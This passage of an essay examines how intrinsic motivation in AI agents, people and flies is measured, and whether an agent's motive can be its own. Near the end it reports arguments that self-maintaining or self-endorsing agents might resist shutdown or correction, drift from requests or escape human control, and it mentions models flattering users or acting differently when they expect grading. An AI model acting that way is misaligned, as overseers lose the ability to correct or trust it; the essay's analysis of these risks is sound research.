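Deci's free-choice measure records what people do when nobody seems to require anything of them. To use it on an agent, the experimenter has to give the agent a way to stop, because many programs run in a loop that never lets them. The experimenter should also vary the order of the options, since an agent may take whichever is listed first. The test shows which option the agent prefers, but that preference could still come from an instruction or a quirk of training.

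The strongest evidence usually comes from editing the supposed cause, as Cloos and colleagues did when they deleted notes from their island agents' files. If changing only the robot's estimate of what it will learn changes which box it opens, that estimate helps to cause the choice. The researcher must edit something the policy uses. Switching off the program that calculated the reward in training would not affect a frozen policy. Editing something irrelevant as a comparison helps to show that the behaviour did not change merely because someone disturbed the network.

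Finally, a researcher can predict how an agent would behave under each of several rival motives, and see which prediction comes closest to the observed behaviour. This can rule out some motives, but the one that fits best is only the best of those tested. It is often the only practical test for people and animals, because researchers can't change their beliefs and memories as precisely as they can an artificial agent's.

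### Asking language models how motivated they are

Researchers can also ask a language model directly about its motivation. In *Motivation in Large Language Models*, Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026) asked five models, all now old (Gemini 2.0 Flash, GPT-4o, GPT-4o Mini, Llama 3.1 8B and Mistral 7B), to rate from 0 to 100 how motivated they were to do each of 1,305 tasks. The models tended to give high ratings to tasks such as explaining code and low ratings to tasks such as counting to a billion.

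The ratings were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between the first and second time the models rated every task. In separate sessions, each model had to pick one of two tasks and do it. When a model picked the same task both times it faced a pair, it had rated that task about 12 points higher on average than the other.

However, the researchers stopped each model as soon as it named its choice, so it never had to do the task it chose. The choice is therefore closer to a second rating than to Deci's measure, which records how people spend their time.

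In another part of the study, the models carried out the tasks and a language model graded the results. The motivation ratings correlated with the overall grades at 0.33 to 0.41, depending on when and how the researchers asked about motivation, so they account for roughly 11% to 17% of the variation in grades. Ability could explain some of this correlation. The list included physical actions and other tasks at the limits of what the models could do, and the models sometimes cited inability when explaining low ratings. A model may rate such a task low and do it badly without trying any less hard.

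Nahum and colleagues then added a sentence before the task. A promise of $1,000 raised the ratings and made models more likely to choose the task. A claim that the task was too difficult and that effort would make no difference lowered the ratings by more than the promise raised them. It also made models avoid the task and give shorter, worse answers. The encouraging sentences reliably raised ratings, but their effect on the quality of the work was mixed.

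The study concludes that the models behave as if they have motivation, and it makes no claim about an inner state. A simpler reading is that the models reproduce the way people talk about motivation. None of them had any use for $1,000, and they reported high motivation to volunteer at an animal shelter, which they could not do. When 162 people judged a sample of 60 tasks, the models' ratings correlated at 0.47 with what people thought would motivate a typical human and at 0.39 with what they thought would motivate an AI system. The discouraging sentence also included the phrase "no point in trying hard", so a short answer might be simple obedience. *Stated values revealed habits* gives further reasons to distrust such reports, including flattery of the user and awareness of being tested.

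This reading explains the ratings well, but it doesn't necessarily rule out motivation. What people say about their motivation correlates with what they choose and how hard they work. A model that had learned this whole pattern would choose and work in line with what it said, and calling that imitation would make little difference to predicting its behaviour. The study doesn't show that the models learned the whole pattern, because they never did the tasks they had chosen and encouragement did not reliably improve their work.

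The method that Højmark and colleagues used on o3 suggests a better test. A researcher could train one copy of a model on documents in which people love counting and find planning holidays tedious, and another copy on documents with those preferences reversed. If only the copies' ratings of the tasks changed, the ratings would reflect little more than how the model talks about them. If the copies also differed in which task they spent longer on when free to stop, the ratings would reflect something that guides behaviour.

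### Adults, children and agents in Crafter

Lidayan, Du and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsically motivated humans and agents in open-world exploration*, compared people with agents trained on known rewards. Both groups played Crafter, a game similar to Minecraft in which players look for food, fight monsters and make tools. Some achievements depend on others. For example, a player needs wood to make a pickaxe, and the pickaxe to mine coal.

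The study analysed 24 adults and 26 children aged 8 to 12, none of whom had seen the game before. They could play for up to 20 minutes, with no score or stated aim. Children took more than 1,300 actions on average and adults more than 2,700. The researchers also trained 13 agents with each of three rewards, for a million steps each. APT rewarded variety in what the agent encountered, NovelD rewarded a form of information gain, and the third method rewarded the game's achievements directly. A fourth group of agents acted at random.

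Lidayan and colleagues scored how far each player got and calculated three quantities from the record of play. They defined a player's situation as the object in front of the player, the player's possessions and any improvement in health or food, and left out actions that only moved the player.

| Quantity | How they measured it | What raises it |
|---|---|---|
| Entropy | How evenly the player's time was spread over different situations | Getting into many situations |
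| Information gain | The growth in log(1 + N), averaged over actions, where N is how often the player had tried an action in a situation | Trying new combinations |
| Empowerment | One-step empowerment in each situation, added up | Finding situations where different actions have different, reliable effects |

The measure of information gain counts novelty, whether or not the player learned anything. With base-2 logarithms, trying an action for the first time adds 1 bit and trying it a second time adds 0.58 bits, even if the action never has any effect.

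Adults explored furthest. They did better than the APT and NovelD agents on every score, and better than children on all but one. NovelD agents did about as well as children, except that they covered less of the map.

The APT agents were rewarded for variety, but they ended up with lower entropy than NovelD agents and agents rewarded for achievements. Inferring the agents' rewards from their entropy would therefore have given the wrong answer. The APT agents' entropy may have been lower partly because APT measures variety in features that its own network has learned, which need not match the situations the researchers counted.

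Progress on achievements was associated with entropy and empowerment in both adults and children, but with information gain only in adults. *Intrinsically-Motivated Humans and Agents in Open-World Exploration*, an earlier 2025 preprint by the same researchers, found no reliable link with information gain in adults, so that link seems less secure. In all groups, entropy rose quickly and then levelled off, while empowerment kept rising.

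The published paper suggests that empowerment, along with information gain and entropy, appeared to drive people's performance. The correlations are weak evidence for this. A pickaxe lets a player affect stone and coal, so making progress raises measured empowerment whatever the player wants. Total measured empowerment also grows as the player finds more situations. The study included no agents trained to seek empowerment, so it could not compare people with such agents.

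Another possibility, suggested by some of the children's remarks, is that they were pursuing meat and tools. Children who more often stated goals aloud, such as "I need meat!", tended to achieve more, although this analysis included only ten children. None of the three quantities is defined in terms of meat or tools, but a child who succeeded in getting them would probably score well on two of the three.

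### Real flies and simulated ones

Kutscher, Keller and colleagues (2026), in *Intrinsic Goals for Autonomous Agents*, added brain recordings to this kind of comparison. In an earlier experiment, other researchers had fixed nine fruit flies by the head and let them walk on a floating ball in the dark. The flies made 3,786 sharp turns in 270 minutes. Activity in one brain region weakly predicted whether a fly would turn left or right about 8 to 15 seconds ahead.

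Kutscher and colleagues built agents with a realistic simulated fly body. Ten times a second, an agent chose to walk forward, turn (gently or sharply, to either side), stop or groom. They trained 20 agents, each with a different intrinsic reward. The rewards included prediction error, several kinds of empowerment, and DIAYN's reward for distinguishable skills. They then froze each agent's policy and ran it on a simulated ball nine times, for half an hour each time, without sight or smell.

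Nine of the 20 agents never turned, or turned only one way. For the other 11, the researchers trained a simple program to predict the direction of a turn from what happened 8 to 15 seconds earlier, where guessing would score 50%.

| | Predicting from brain or network activity | Predicting from earlier movement |
|---|---|---|
| Flies | 66.5% | 60.5% |
| DIAYN | 82.1% | 74.7% |
| NGU, a novelty reward | 65.4% | 66.3% |
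| MAX, a reward for disagreement between models | 50.0% | 92.2% |

Internal activity was more informative than movement in both the flies and the DIAYN agent, by a ratio of about 1.1 in each case. Movement alone is a poor guide because an agent's movements can be highly predictable without resembling a fly's. The MAX agent, for example, made 18,486 right turns and only 4 left turns.

DIAYN also came closest to reproducing the differences between individual flies. One fly made 140 of its 142 turns to the left, while another made 543 of 570 to the right. The DIAYN agent kept one skill throughout each run, and its nine runs varied about as widely as the flies did. Patterns in its network were related to forward speed and turning speed in roughly the same way as activity in the two halves of the fly's brain region. Kutscher and colleagues conclude that, of the rewards they tested, DIAYN best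 accounts for the flies' spontaneous behaviour.

That conclusion is reasonable as a ranking, but each reward had only one training run, so luck may have affected the order. Some agents may also have failed because they had learned to move with sight and smell and then had to move without them. The percentages overstate the resemblance between DIAYN and the flies. A program that predicted the agent's turns from its body sensors alone scored 79.1%, so the network's internal activity added only about 3 points.

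The prediction method has a further weakness, because it pooled turns from all nine flies. The published counts imply that knowing only which fly was turning, and guessing "left" for the six flies with an above-average share of left turns, would score about 63%, against 66.5% for the brain activity. If the program could identify individual flies from the recordings, much of its success might come from their lasting habits. The same problem applies to the DIAYN agent, whose network receives the number of its current skill at every step. Some of the flies' one-sidedness may not be a habit, since the researchers who recorded them attribute part of it to how each fly was mounted on the ball.

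Kutscher and colleagues suggest that each fly explores in one fairly fixed way, and that evolution favours variety across the population. If so, no individual fly seeks variety. The formula would describe what selection favoured, and treating it as the fly's motive would be the same mistake as treating a training reward as the agent's aim.

### What a match supports

Behaviour that fits a motive is evidence for it only to the extent that other motives would have been less likely to produce that behaviour. Suppose an observer thinks the box-opening robot is equally likely to be seeking patterns or opening red boxes out of habit. Watching it open red boxes leaves the odds at 1 to 1, because both explanations predict this. Now suppose the patterns move to the blue boxes, and that a pattern-seeker would switch to those boxes nine times in ten, but a robot with a habit would switch only one time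 in ten. If the robot switches, the odds rise to 9 to 1 in favour of pattern-seeking.

The Crafter correlations are weak evidence for empowerment, since a player who wanted better tools would produce them too. The fly study rules out more, because many of its agents behaved quite unlike flies. But it left out an obvious alternative, an agent with no aim that prefers to turn one way throughout each run. Such an agent might reproduce both the variation between flies and some of the early signs of a turn.

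A match in neural activity can rule out a model that behaves correctly but works differently inside. But the match doesn't show that the animal or agent uses the matching activity, let alone that it wants what the formula rewards. To find out whether the activity helps cause a turn, a researcher would have to change it and see whether the fly turns the other way.

A builder is in a better position than someone studying flies, because the builder can edit every part of an artificial agent. If the robot opens boxes without earning points, follows the patterns when they move, chooses a new pattern over resting, and changes its choice when someone edits what it expects to learn, we can fairly say it seeks new patterns under those conditions. It may still want them for some further purpose. The late version of o3 also kept its promises when it believed a grader rewarded honesty, so the builder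 should include trials in which the agent has no reason to expect a score for looking curious.

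## Judge whether the motive is the agent's own

Suppose the box-opening robot has passed every test and does seek new patterns. Its builder still chose learning progress as its reward. Philosophers disagree about whether this makes the motive less the robot's own. Some ask whether the robot could revise the motive. Others ask whether it acts for reasons, has anything to lose, or would endorse the motive on reflection.

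### A standard that learning cannot change

The strongest argument against calling the robot's motive its own comes from reinforcement learning theory. Sripada starts from the premise that a learner needs a standard of success before it can learn anything. In reinforcement learning, that standard is the reward function. Learning adjusts the agent's value estimates and policy to better meet the standard, but does not change the standard itself.

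Suppose an agent gets a reward of 10 for cheese and 0 for grapes. If it eats grapes a hundred times, its estimate for grapes settles at the correct value, 0. No experience could teach it that the two rewards should be swapped, because the only error it can learn from is earning less reward than it could have. Once its estimates are accurate and it makes no mistakes, it always chooses cheese.

Sripada then imagines an agent with a bad reward function. The agent cannot knowingly and competently do something good instead, and it cannot learn a better reward function. Sripada concludes that the agent is not morally responsible for its bad actions, meaning that blaming or punishing it would be inappropriate.

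The fixed part may be quite general. In Sripada's example, a person starts out liking athletic displays and the company of family and friends, and through these becomes attached to the Detroit Lions, a football team. Biology did not specify that attachment. A reinforcement learner can therefore come to care about things that nobody chose for it in advance, although the basis for caring about them was present from the start.

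Sripada contrasts this argument with two older ones that sceptics about moral responsibility use. Peter van Inwagen argued that if determinism is true, the distant past and the laws of nature settle what people do, and nobody controls either. Galen Strawson argued that people are responsible for an action only if they are responsible for the desires behind it. Sripada claims to need neither premise, but the last step of his argument still rests on an intuition, apparently that agents are not to blame if they could not have done otherwise.

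Harry Frankfurt challenged that intuition in 1969. In examples like his, a man decides to do something wrong and does it, unaware that a bystander would have forced him to if he had hesitated. He had no alternative, but he still seems blameworthy because the bystander did nothing. Unlike the bystander, a reward function helps produce the agent's choice. But it does so through the agent's own learning and planning, and Sripada needs to explain why that excuses the agent.

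The argument also assumes that the reward function sets the agent's aim. The agent rewarded for collecting a coin learned to run to the right, and did so competently. Its failure to seek the coin is a mistake only if the coin was its aim. If Turner is right that training need not make reward the aim, Sripada's argument fits an agent that acts on stored estimates of reward much better than it fits a trained network that learned a different aim.

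### Five attempts to rescue the agent

Sripada rejects five replies. One is that the agent with the cheese is absurdly simple, whereas a real agent may deliberate, plan and control its impulses in a vast range of situations. Sripada answers that adding situations leaves the reward function just as fixed.

The argument that the reward function constrains an agent's behaviour applies only to agents with accurate value estimates. *Toward Enactive Artificial Intelligence* (Rafiee and Sutton, 2026) discusses the hypothesis that the world is orders of magnitude larger than any agent in it. If so, real agents will often have inaccurate estimates and do things that a perfectly informed version of them would not. Their behaviour is then less constrained, but their motives are no more their own, because they depart from the reward function only through ignorance.

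Adding randomness helps even less. An agent that ignores its value estimates one time in ten will sometimes choose the grapes, but not because of anything about grapes. Sripada is surely right that randomness only makes the agent harder to predict.

Someone might instead let the agent learn its reward function, much as Singh and colleagues searched for one for their simulated bird. Sripada answers that a fixed higher-order reward function would have to judge the candidates. This is correct, but it applies to humans too. Any revision that isn't arbitrary needs a standard, so no being could choose all its standards. Fixed standards also vary widely in how much they leave open, from "adopt the aims that bring the most cheese," which settles nearly everything, to "adopt the aims you would still accept after hearing the objections," which settles very little.

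In the fourth reply, the agent gets a reward for doing whatever morality requires and can work out what that is. Sripada imagines that this agent starts out willing to deceive others for its own gain. It then asks whether it could want everyone to act on that principle, finds that it could not, and gives up deceiving people. Sripada answers that a designer could equally have built an agent to do whatever its selfish interests require. That agent might follow the same reasoning to the same conclusion without being motivated by it.

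This shows that the honest agent was lucky in its design, but honesty can still be the agent's own aim, because the agent reached it by reasoning and could explain why.

The last reply is an analogy between aims and beliefs. Suppose a coin is either fair or biased to land heads nine times in ten. One observer starts out 10% confident that it is biased and another 90% confident. After ten heads in a row, the first is about 98% confident and the second more than 99.9%, so their starting beliefs hardly matter. Perhaps agents with different reward functions would also converge on the right aims, given enough experience.

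Sripada answers that this comparison pairs the wrong things. Beliefs correspond to an agent's value estimates, since both change with evidence. The reward function corresponds to the measure that makes some beliefs better than others, which no number of coin tosses changes. One such measure is the Brier score, the squared difference between a stated probability and the outcome (counted as 1 or 0).

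This is the best of Sripada's answers. A builder could still design an agent that is uncertain about what is worth wanting and treats its experience as evidence. But its aims would converge on the right ones only if its experience carried information about what is worth wanting, as coin tosses carry information about a coin's bias. People who believe there are moral facts to discover will be more hopeful about this than people who don't.

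### From blame to ownership

Sripada's conclusion is about moral responsibility. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility*, judging people responsible roughly means crediting them with certain powers and seeing their behaviour as arising from those powers in the right way. To conclude also that an agent's motive isn't its own, someone would have to assume that a motive belongs to an agent only if the agent could revise it.

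That premise is implausible. A dog probably cannot revise its desire to go for a walk, and few people would hold it morally responsible for barking at the door, but the desire is still the dog's. Sripada even assumes that the agent has motives, by treating the reward function as establishing what the agent seeks for its own sake.

The argument also applies to people if they are reinforcement learners, a view Sripada defends elsewhere but describes here as an open empirical question. If they are, biology determined a child's curiosity much as a builder determined the robot's, and the argument gives no reason to think that the robot's curiosity is less its own than the child's.

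### Acting for reasons

*Machine Learning, Functions and Goals* takes a more favourable view of artificial agents, based on what they can do with the goals they have. Butlin argues that programs trained by reinforcement learning are agents, while spam filters and image classifiers are not. Both kinds of program learn to respond differently to different inputs. But a spam filter learns to judge each message separately, whereas reinforcement learning takes account of how one action affects what the agent can do next. The robot in the hall learned to walk to the shelf, although this brought no immediate reward, because it could open a box there.

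Butlin (2023) goes further in *Reinforcement learning and artificial agency*, arguing that agents that use a model of the world to look ahead can act for reasons. Suppose two robots both walk to a shelf. The first has stored a value of 2.7 for walking. The second has a model in which walking leads to the shelf, the shelf holds a box, and opening the box brings a reward of 3. The second robot represents facts that, given its goal, count in favour of walking, and it acts on them.

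Dung, in *Understanding Artificial Agency*, thinks this sets the standard too low. A person's brain may calculate the results of possible arm movements, but if the person cannot reflect on those calculations, they are hardly that person's reasons. Dung proposes that an agent acts for reasons if it has beliefs that it can combine with different desires and correct in light of evidence, and if it can also think about its reasons as reasons and approve or reject them. Dung leaves open whether a less sophisticated agent could own its reasons in some other way.

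Dung compares agents along five dimensions, including acting for reasons. The table applies all five to the language-model agents that played on the simulated island.

| Dimension | What counts towards it | The agents on the island |
|---|---|---|
| Goal-directedness | Seeking certain states, and at a higher level choosing actions for their expected results | Built towers and tried different ways of throwing blocks |
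| Autonomy | Starting to act unprompted, and at a higher level learning and developing new goals | Needed prompts to continue, but invented goals such as juggling |
| Efficacy | Affecting the world without anyone's help | Changed only a simulated world |
| Planning | Taking steps that pay off later | One kept up a drawing project for 25 hours with the help of notes |
| Intentionality | Having beliefs, and reflecting on one's reasons | One rejected a record because it didn't meet its aim |

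The island agents don't fit the second row well. Dung treats developing new goals as a higher level of autonomy, which an agent reaches after it can start acting by itself, but these agents invented goals and still needed prompting. A smoke alarm can start by itself, but nobody thinks it has a motive of its own. Developing new goals therefore seems much more relevant to whether a motive is the agent's own.

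Dung also holds that the more an agent's behaviour depends on innate dispositions, the more its designer still controls it. A motive can therefore be more or less the agent's own. The box-opening robot's builder gave it a general drive to learn, but its current interest in blue boxes came from its own experience.

In 2025, the philosopher and psychology researcher Frank Martela argued that some language-model agents have free will. According to Neuroscience News' *Does AI Have Free Will?*, he requires an agent to have intentions, genuine alternatives and control over its actions. ZME Science's *Does AI have free will?* explains that an agent has control when its own states or intentions cause its actions, rather than chance or outside force. Martela thinks two agents meet all three conditions: Voyager, which plays *Minecraft*, and Spitenik, an imaginary assassin drone.

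Martela calls this functional free will. An agent has it if observers cannot understand and predict its behaviour without assuming that it has goals, faces alternatives and acts on its intentions. This is a reasonable basis for calling the drone an agent, but it doesn't show whose motive the drone acts on. A drone could choose its route and timing while its operators decided whom it should kill. Martela accepts that free will is not enough for moral responsibility, and it doesn't seem enough for having a motive of one's own either.

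### Something to lose

An agent could plan and weigh reasons even if no outcome made it better or worse off. Some philosophers and biologists think that artificial agents lack this stake in what happens. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether an agent can evaluate its own behaviour and whether the standard it uses comes from the agent. A reinforcement learner can judge how well its actions turned out over time, but it uses a standard set by someone else. Rafiee and Sutton think that intrinsic rewards make the standard less rigid, but that full autonomy would require it to arise from the agent's own organisation.

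The philosopher Hans Jonas explained why living things might have such a standard. A living thing exists only as long as it keeps itself going, whereas a robot on a shelf goes on existing without doing anything. Food therefore matters to a bacterium regardless of what anyone else wants from it.

*Artificial Intelligence is Algorithmic Mimicry* (Jaeger, 2023) describes how a cell keeps itself alive. The cell's metabolism makes proteins and other parts, which fold and fit together properly only in the right chemical surroundings. To maintain those surroundings, the cell needs a membrane and proteins that carry substances across it, which it also has to make. Each process depends on the others. Jaeger concludes that staying alive is the cell's own goal, since "nobody told it to do so". A program, by contrast, gets its instructions, data and computer from people, so Jaeger thinks it always acts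 on someone else's behalf.

Jaeger also denies that a robot body would make a difference. Engineers keep a computer's hardware and software as separate as possible so that the same hardware can run many programs. In a cell, the equivalent of the software produces the machinery that reads it.

Froese and Ziemke (2009), in *Enactive artificial intelligence*, turned this view into requirements for building agents. Guckelsberger and Salge explain in *Does Empowerment Maximisation Allow for Enactive Artificial Agents?* that the agent must generate its own identity as a system, and must regulate its interactions with the world to stay within the limits of survival. The second requirement draws on earlier work by Ezequiel Di Paolo, and means that an agent has to detect when it is drifting towards its limits and turn back in time.

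A robot that has to recharge doesn't clearly refute the claim that only living things have anything to lose. If it doesn't act, its battery runs down and it stops, but its owner can recharge it and it will carry on as before, whereas a starved animal stays dead. The robot would be more like the animal if losing power erased everything it had learned, and more like it still if it had to make its own replacement parts.

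Guckelsberger and Salge add that maintaining an energy level is not enough because someone can switch off a robot with a full battery. They suggest that the robot should maintain its empowerment. Switching the robot off reduces its empowerment to zero, and the robot can do nothing to restore it. A robot that preserves its control also preserves its ability to go on preserving control, which they compare to the way an organism maintains itself. They accept that empowerment doesn't make a robot's existence fragile in the first place. They also haven't shown that the robot would create a boundary around itself, as a cell does with its membrane.

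Their claim that zero empowerment marks death is doubtful too. A patient under general anaesthetic has no control over anything they perceive, but is alive and will wake up. In Belikov's example, an agent chooses 0 or 1 twice. Its one-step empowerment is zero at each step, even though it can determine the result by planning both choices.

It is also unclear what a robot would have to maintain. Rafiee and Sutton ask whether it should be the battery, the hardware or what the robot has learned. Beer and Di Paolo (2023), in *The theoretical foundations of enaction*, distinguish systemic, processual and thermodynamic fragility. They illustrate these with a glider, a pattern that moves in the mathematical Game of Life. A collision can destroy a glider, but a glider never has to find food. A builder who wants a robot to have something to lose must therefore decide which kind of fragility matters.

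*Interoceptive machine framework* (2026) describes a range of views on this. The strictest ties autonomy to metabolism, which rules out present machines. More moderate views could treat a robot that keeps itself within workable limits as a step towards autonomy. The paper adds that, whichever view is right, such regulation can make robots more robust and adaptable.

Curiosity is a harder test for the organism-based view than batteries are. Harlow's monkeys worked on puzzles that brought them no food. If things matter to an animal only because they affect its survival, it is hard to see why the puzzles mattered to the monkeys. Curiosity may well have helped their ancestors survive. This explains why monkeys are curious, but it doesn't explain what a monkey has to lose if it fails to solve a puzzle.

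A better defence extends self-maintenance beyond the body. *Robotics Inspired in the Organism* (Di Paolo, 2010) considers whether habits are a higher form of self-sustaining identity. *Sensorimotor teleology and goal-directedness* (Barandiaran and Rama) argues that behaviour fails when an agent's goals and learned ways of moving and sensing do not fit together. Its example is a well-known error in infants. After finding a toy several times in one place, a baby watches someone hide it in a second place but still reaches for the first. The baby wants the toy, so the reach fails by the baby's own standard, even though its life isn't in danger.

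If this is enough for success and failure to matter to an agent, survival is no longer necessary. The difference between organisms and robots is then much less sharp, because a robot without a metabolism could also have goals and habits that depend on one another. *Living systems* challenges the organism-based view more directly, arguing that the relationship between organisms and their surroundings doesn't justify the claims about purpose that the view's defenders base on it. If that is right, organisms have no advantage over robots in this respect.

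The organism-based view identifies an important difference, since a living thing can fare well or badly in a way that a parked robot cannot. But it is less convincing as a test of whose motive an agent acts on, because a hunger striker's motive is clearly her own even though she acts against her own survival.

### Endorsing a motive

The hunger striker also wants to eat, but she doesn't want that desire to decide what she does. In 1971, Frankfurt used a similar case to explain what makes a motive someone's own. An addict may crave a drug without endorsing the craving, and want it not to move him. Frankfurt called a creature a "wanton" if it has desires but doesn't care which of them it acts on. Most of the curious robots in this literature would be wantons in this sense.

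A program could represent endorsement as a preference about its own future preferences. Pitis's agent, which chooses between work and play, nearly has such a preference. Today it prefers to play once and then always work, a plan worth 3.20. If it foresees that it will put off work again every day, it can expect to play forever, which is worth only 1.00. It should therefore give up as much as 2.20 for a device that would make it start work tomorrow. It thus rejects tomorrow's preference for play, as the addict rejects his craving. But it accepts the same preference today, so it isn't judging whether play is worth wanting.

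An agent that judges its motive by that same motive will keep a bad one as readily as a good one, like the robot that could rewrite its utility function. Its endorsement is informative only if its standard could have led it to reject the motive.

*Intrinsic and Extrinsic Motivation in Intelligent Systems* (Lieberman, 2020) describes an agent that has its own goals and, when someone gives it a new one, works out whether and how it fits with them. A robot whose goal is to find new patterns might therefore endorse an order to fetch a parcel from a room it has never seen, but not an order to fetch one from a familiar hall.

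This is a usable model of how an agent could adopt someone else's goal, but it doesn't explain what would make the original goals the agent's own. If the agent judged those by a further set of goals, it would need yet another set to judge the further ones. Gary Watson raised the same difficulty for Frankfurt's account of people. A desire about one's desires is still only a desire, so it is unclear why it should count as what the whole person wants. Perhaps an agent's aims are its own if they still support one another after it has examined them, since people seem to have no firmer basis for calling their aims their own.

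A developer could easily train a language model to write that it values its curiosity, but the statement would mean little if the model would have written the same about any other motive. To test this, the developer could train one copy of a model to seek variety and another to prefer routine, and also give each copy a pointless habit, such as always choosing the second option on a list. The developer would then tell both copies where these preferences came from and let them ask for any to be removed.

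If each copy defended every motive it had, its endorsement would not make those motives any more its own. But if a copy kept its interest in variety, asked to have the pointless habit removed, and resisted the habit in the meantime, it would be applying some standard to its own preferences. The builder should repeat the test with different wording, because a model might only be guessing which preferences people expect it to reject.

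Training would have produced that standard too, but this can't be enough to disqualify it, because upbringing helps produce people's standards. An example from the philosopher Alfred Mele suggests what else might matter. Ann, a philosopher, works very hard because she has come to value it. Her colleague Beth has other priorities until brainwashers secretly give her Ann's values overnight. Both women now endorse working hard, but Beth's dedication seems less her own, because the brainwashers overrode the values she had and gave her no chance to assess the change.

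A model's first round of training is more like a childhood than like what happened to Beth overnight, because it has no earlier values to override. Later training could resemble Beth's case if it removed a preference the model would have kept on reflection. So trained endorsement can probably count, depending on how the developers produced it.

By these standards, the box-opening robot's curiosity is its own only in the way that a dog's desire for a walk is the dog's own. The curiosity guides what the robot does, but the robot neither endorses nor rejects it. Agent 10 on the island went a little further by holding its juggling to a stricter rule, but it was still checking whether it had juggled, not whether juggling was worth doing.

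### A synthetic stand-in for interest

Franceschelli and Musolesi (2026), in *On the Creativity of AI Agents*, object that researchers have built only an "approximate, synthetic version of intrinsic motivation". In reinforcement learning, they argue, designers merely give agents an incentive to find solutions with useful features, such as covering neglected possibilities. In theories of creativity, by contrast, a creative person is interested in the task itself, and may choose a different task or reframe the current one to make it more enjoyable.

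This description fits a novelty bonus added to a game score very well. It is less accurate for the agents that Burda and colleagues trained without any score, since those agents had no task for curiosity to serve. But the objection still applies without a task, because even an agent rewarded for information gain ignores what the information is about, unlike a person fascinated by bridges.

Franceschelli and Musolesi also think that language-model agents lack intrinsic motivation because they work only on inputs from outside. Separately, they argue that such agents do not act intentionally, partly because the agents cannot refuse to produce a response. The island experiment supports the point about refusal, since agents that rested still had to answer each prompt with a full stop. But agent 10 reframed a task that had become too easy, which is close to what theories of creativity require.

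Franceschelli and Musolesi are not sure that anyone should build agents with authentic intrinsic motivation. They warn that such an agent might enjoy useless tasks, drift too far from what people asked for, or escape human control. They have a similar worry about agents that set their own goals and write their own reward functions.

Part of this danger arises even when the motive is not the agent's own. An agent with a synthetic reward for watching a noisy screen will also neglect its job if the reward has enough weight. But the builder can reduce that weight, and a simple agent has no preference about the change.

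An agent that endorses its motive is harder to correct because, if it can foresee a change to that motive, it has a reason to prevent it. Having something to lose creates a similar problem. Guckelsberger and Salge expect a robot that maintains its empowerment to try to stop people from switching it off. Trying to make a motive more fully the agent's own in either way is therefore likely to make the agent harder to direct, so builders have good reason to decide first what the agent may refuse and who can overrule it.

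### Motive and consciousness

Whether an agent has a motive of its own is a different question from whether it is conscious, but some accounts tie the two together, as Franceschelli and Musolesi do explicitly. They hold that a state can be intentional only if the agent could, at least in principle, think or experience it consciously, and that people who act from intrinsic motivation experience the action as their own. On this view, a machine without consciousness might do something creative, but it couldn't be creative or intrinsically motivated in the full sense.

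In Jaeger's view, a bacterium swimming towards food is an agent, and needs no cognition or intention to be one. But Jaeger thinks cognition and consciousness require this kind of agency, so a program that lacks it cannot become conscious.

Dung defines all five dimensions of agency without mentioning experience, for two reasons. Consciousness is so hard to investigate that defining agency in terms of it would make agency equally hard to establish. A separate concept of agency can also explain differences between animals or machines that have nothing to do with what they feel. Dung leaves open whether some forms of agency do in fact require consciousness. Martela likewise says that functional free will doesn't imply consciousness, and Sripada's argument would be the same whether or not the agent was conscious.

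Frankfurt's account requires consciousness only if reflection has to be conscious. Dung's version, in which an agent represents its reasons and approves or rejects them, doesn't require consciousness. It seems better for judging machines, because researchers can test whether approving or rejecting a motive changes what an agent does. But it leaves out the satisfaction that Ryan and Deci put at the centre of intrinsic motivation, if satisfaction has to be felt, because an agent could endorse a motive without enjoying anything it did.
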